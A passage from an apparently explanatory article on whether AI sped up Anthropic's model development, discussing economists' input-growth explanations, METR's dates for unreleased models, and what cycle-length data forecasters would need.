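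Naam also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also spends money on staff, data and experiments. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how those inputs grew before and after October 2025, which wouldn't require revealing its methods.

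### What companies have published about cycle length

No leading developer appears to have published the full length of its development cycles. The closest evidence is a set of dates in METR's assessment. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

Models that finish a month or two apart don't necessarily take a month or two to develop. If three teams each need 24 weeks for a model and start eight weeks apart, the company completes a model every eight weeks even though no development cycle has become shorter. Some of the models may also share most of their development. On METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks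 of progress at the new rate. In the post, dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models.

OpenAI reports that agents have cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one, but this shortens only the research stage. To measure the full cycle, forecasters would need the dates when work on each model began, training started and ended, and testing finished. They could then calculate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from shorter cycles and how much from larger gains per model.
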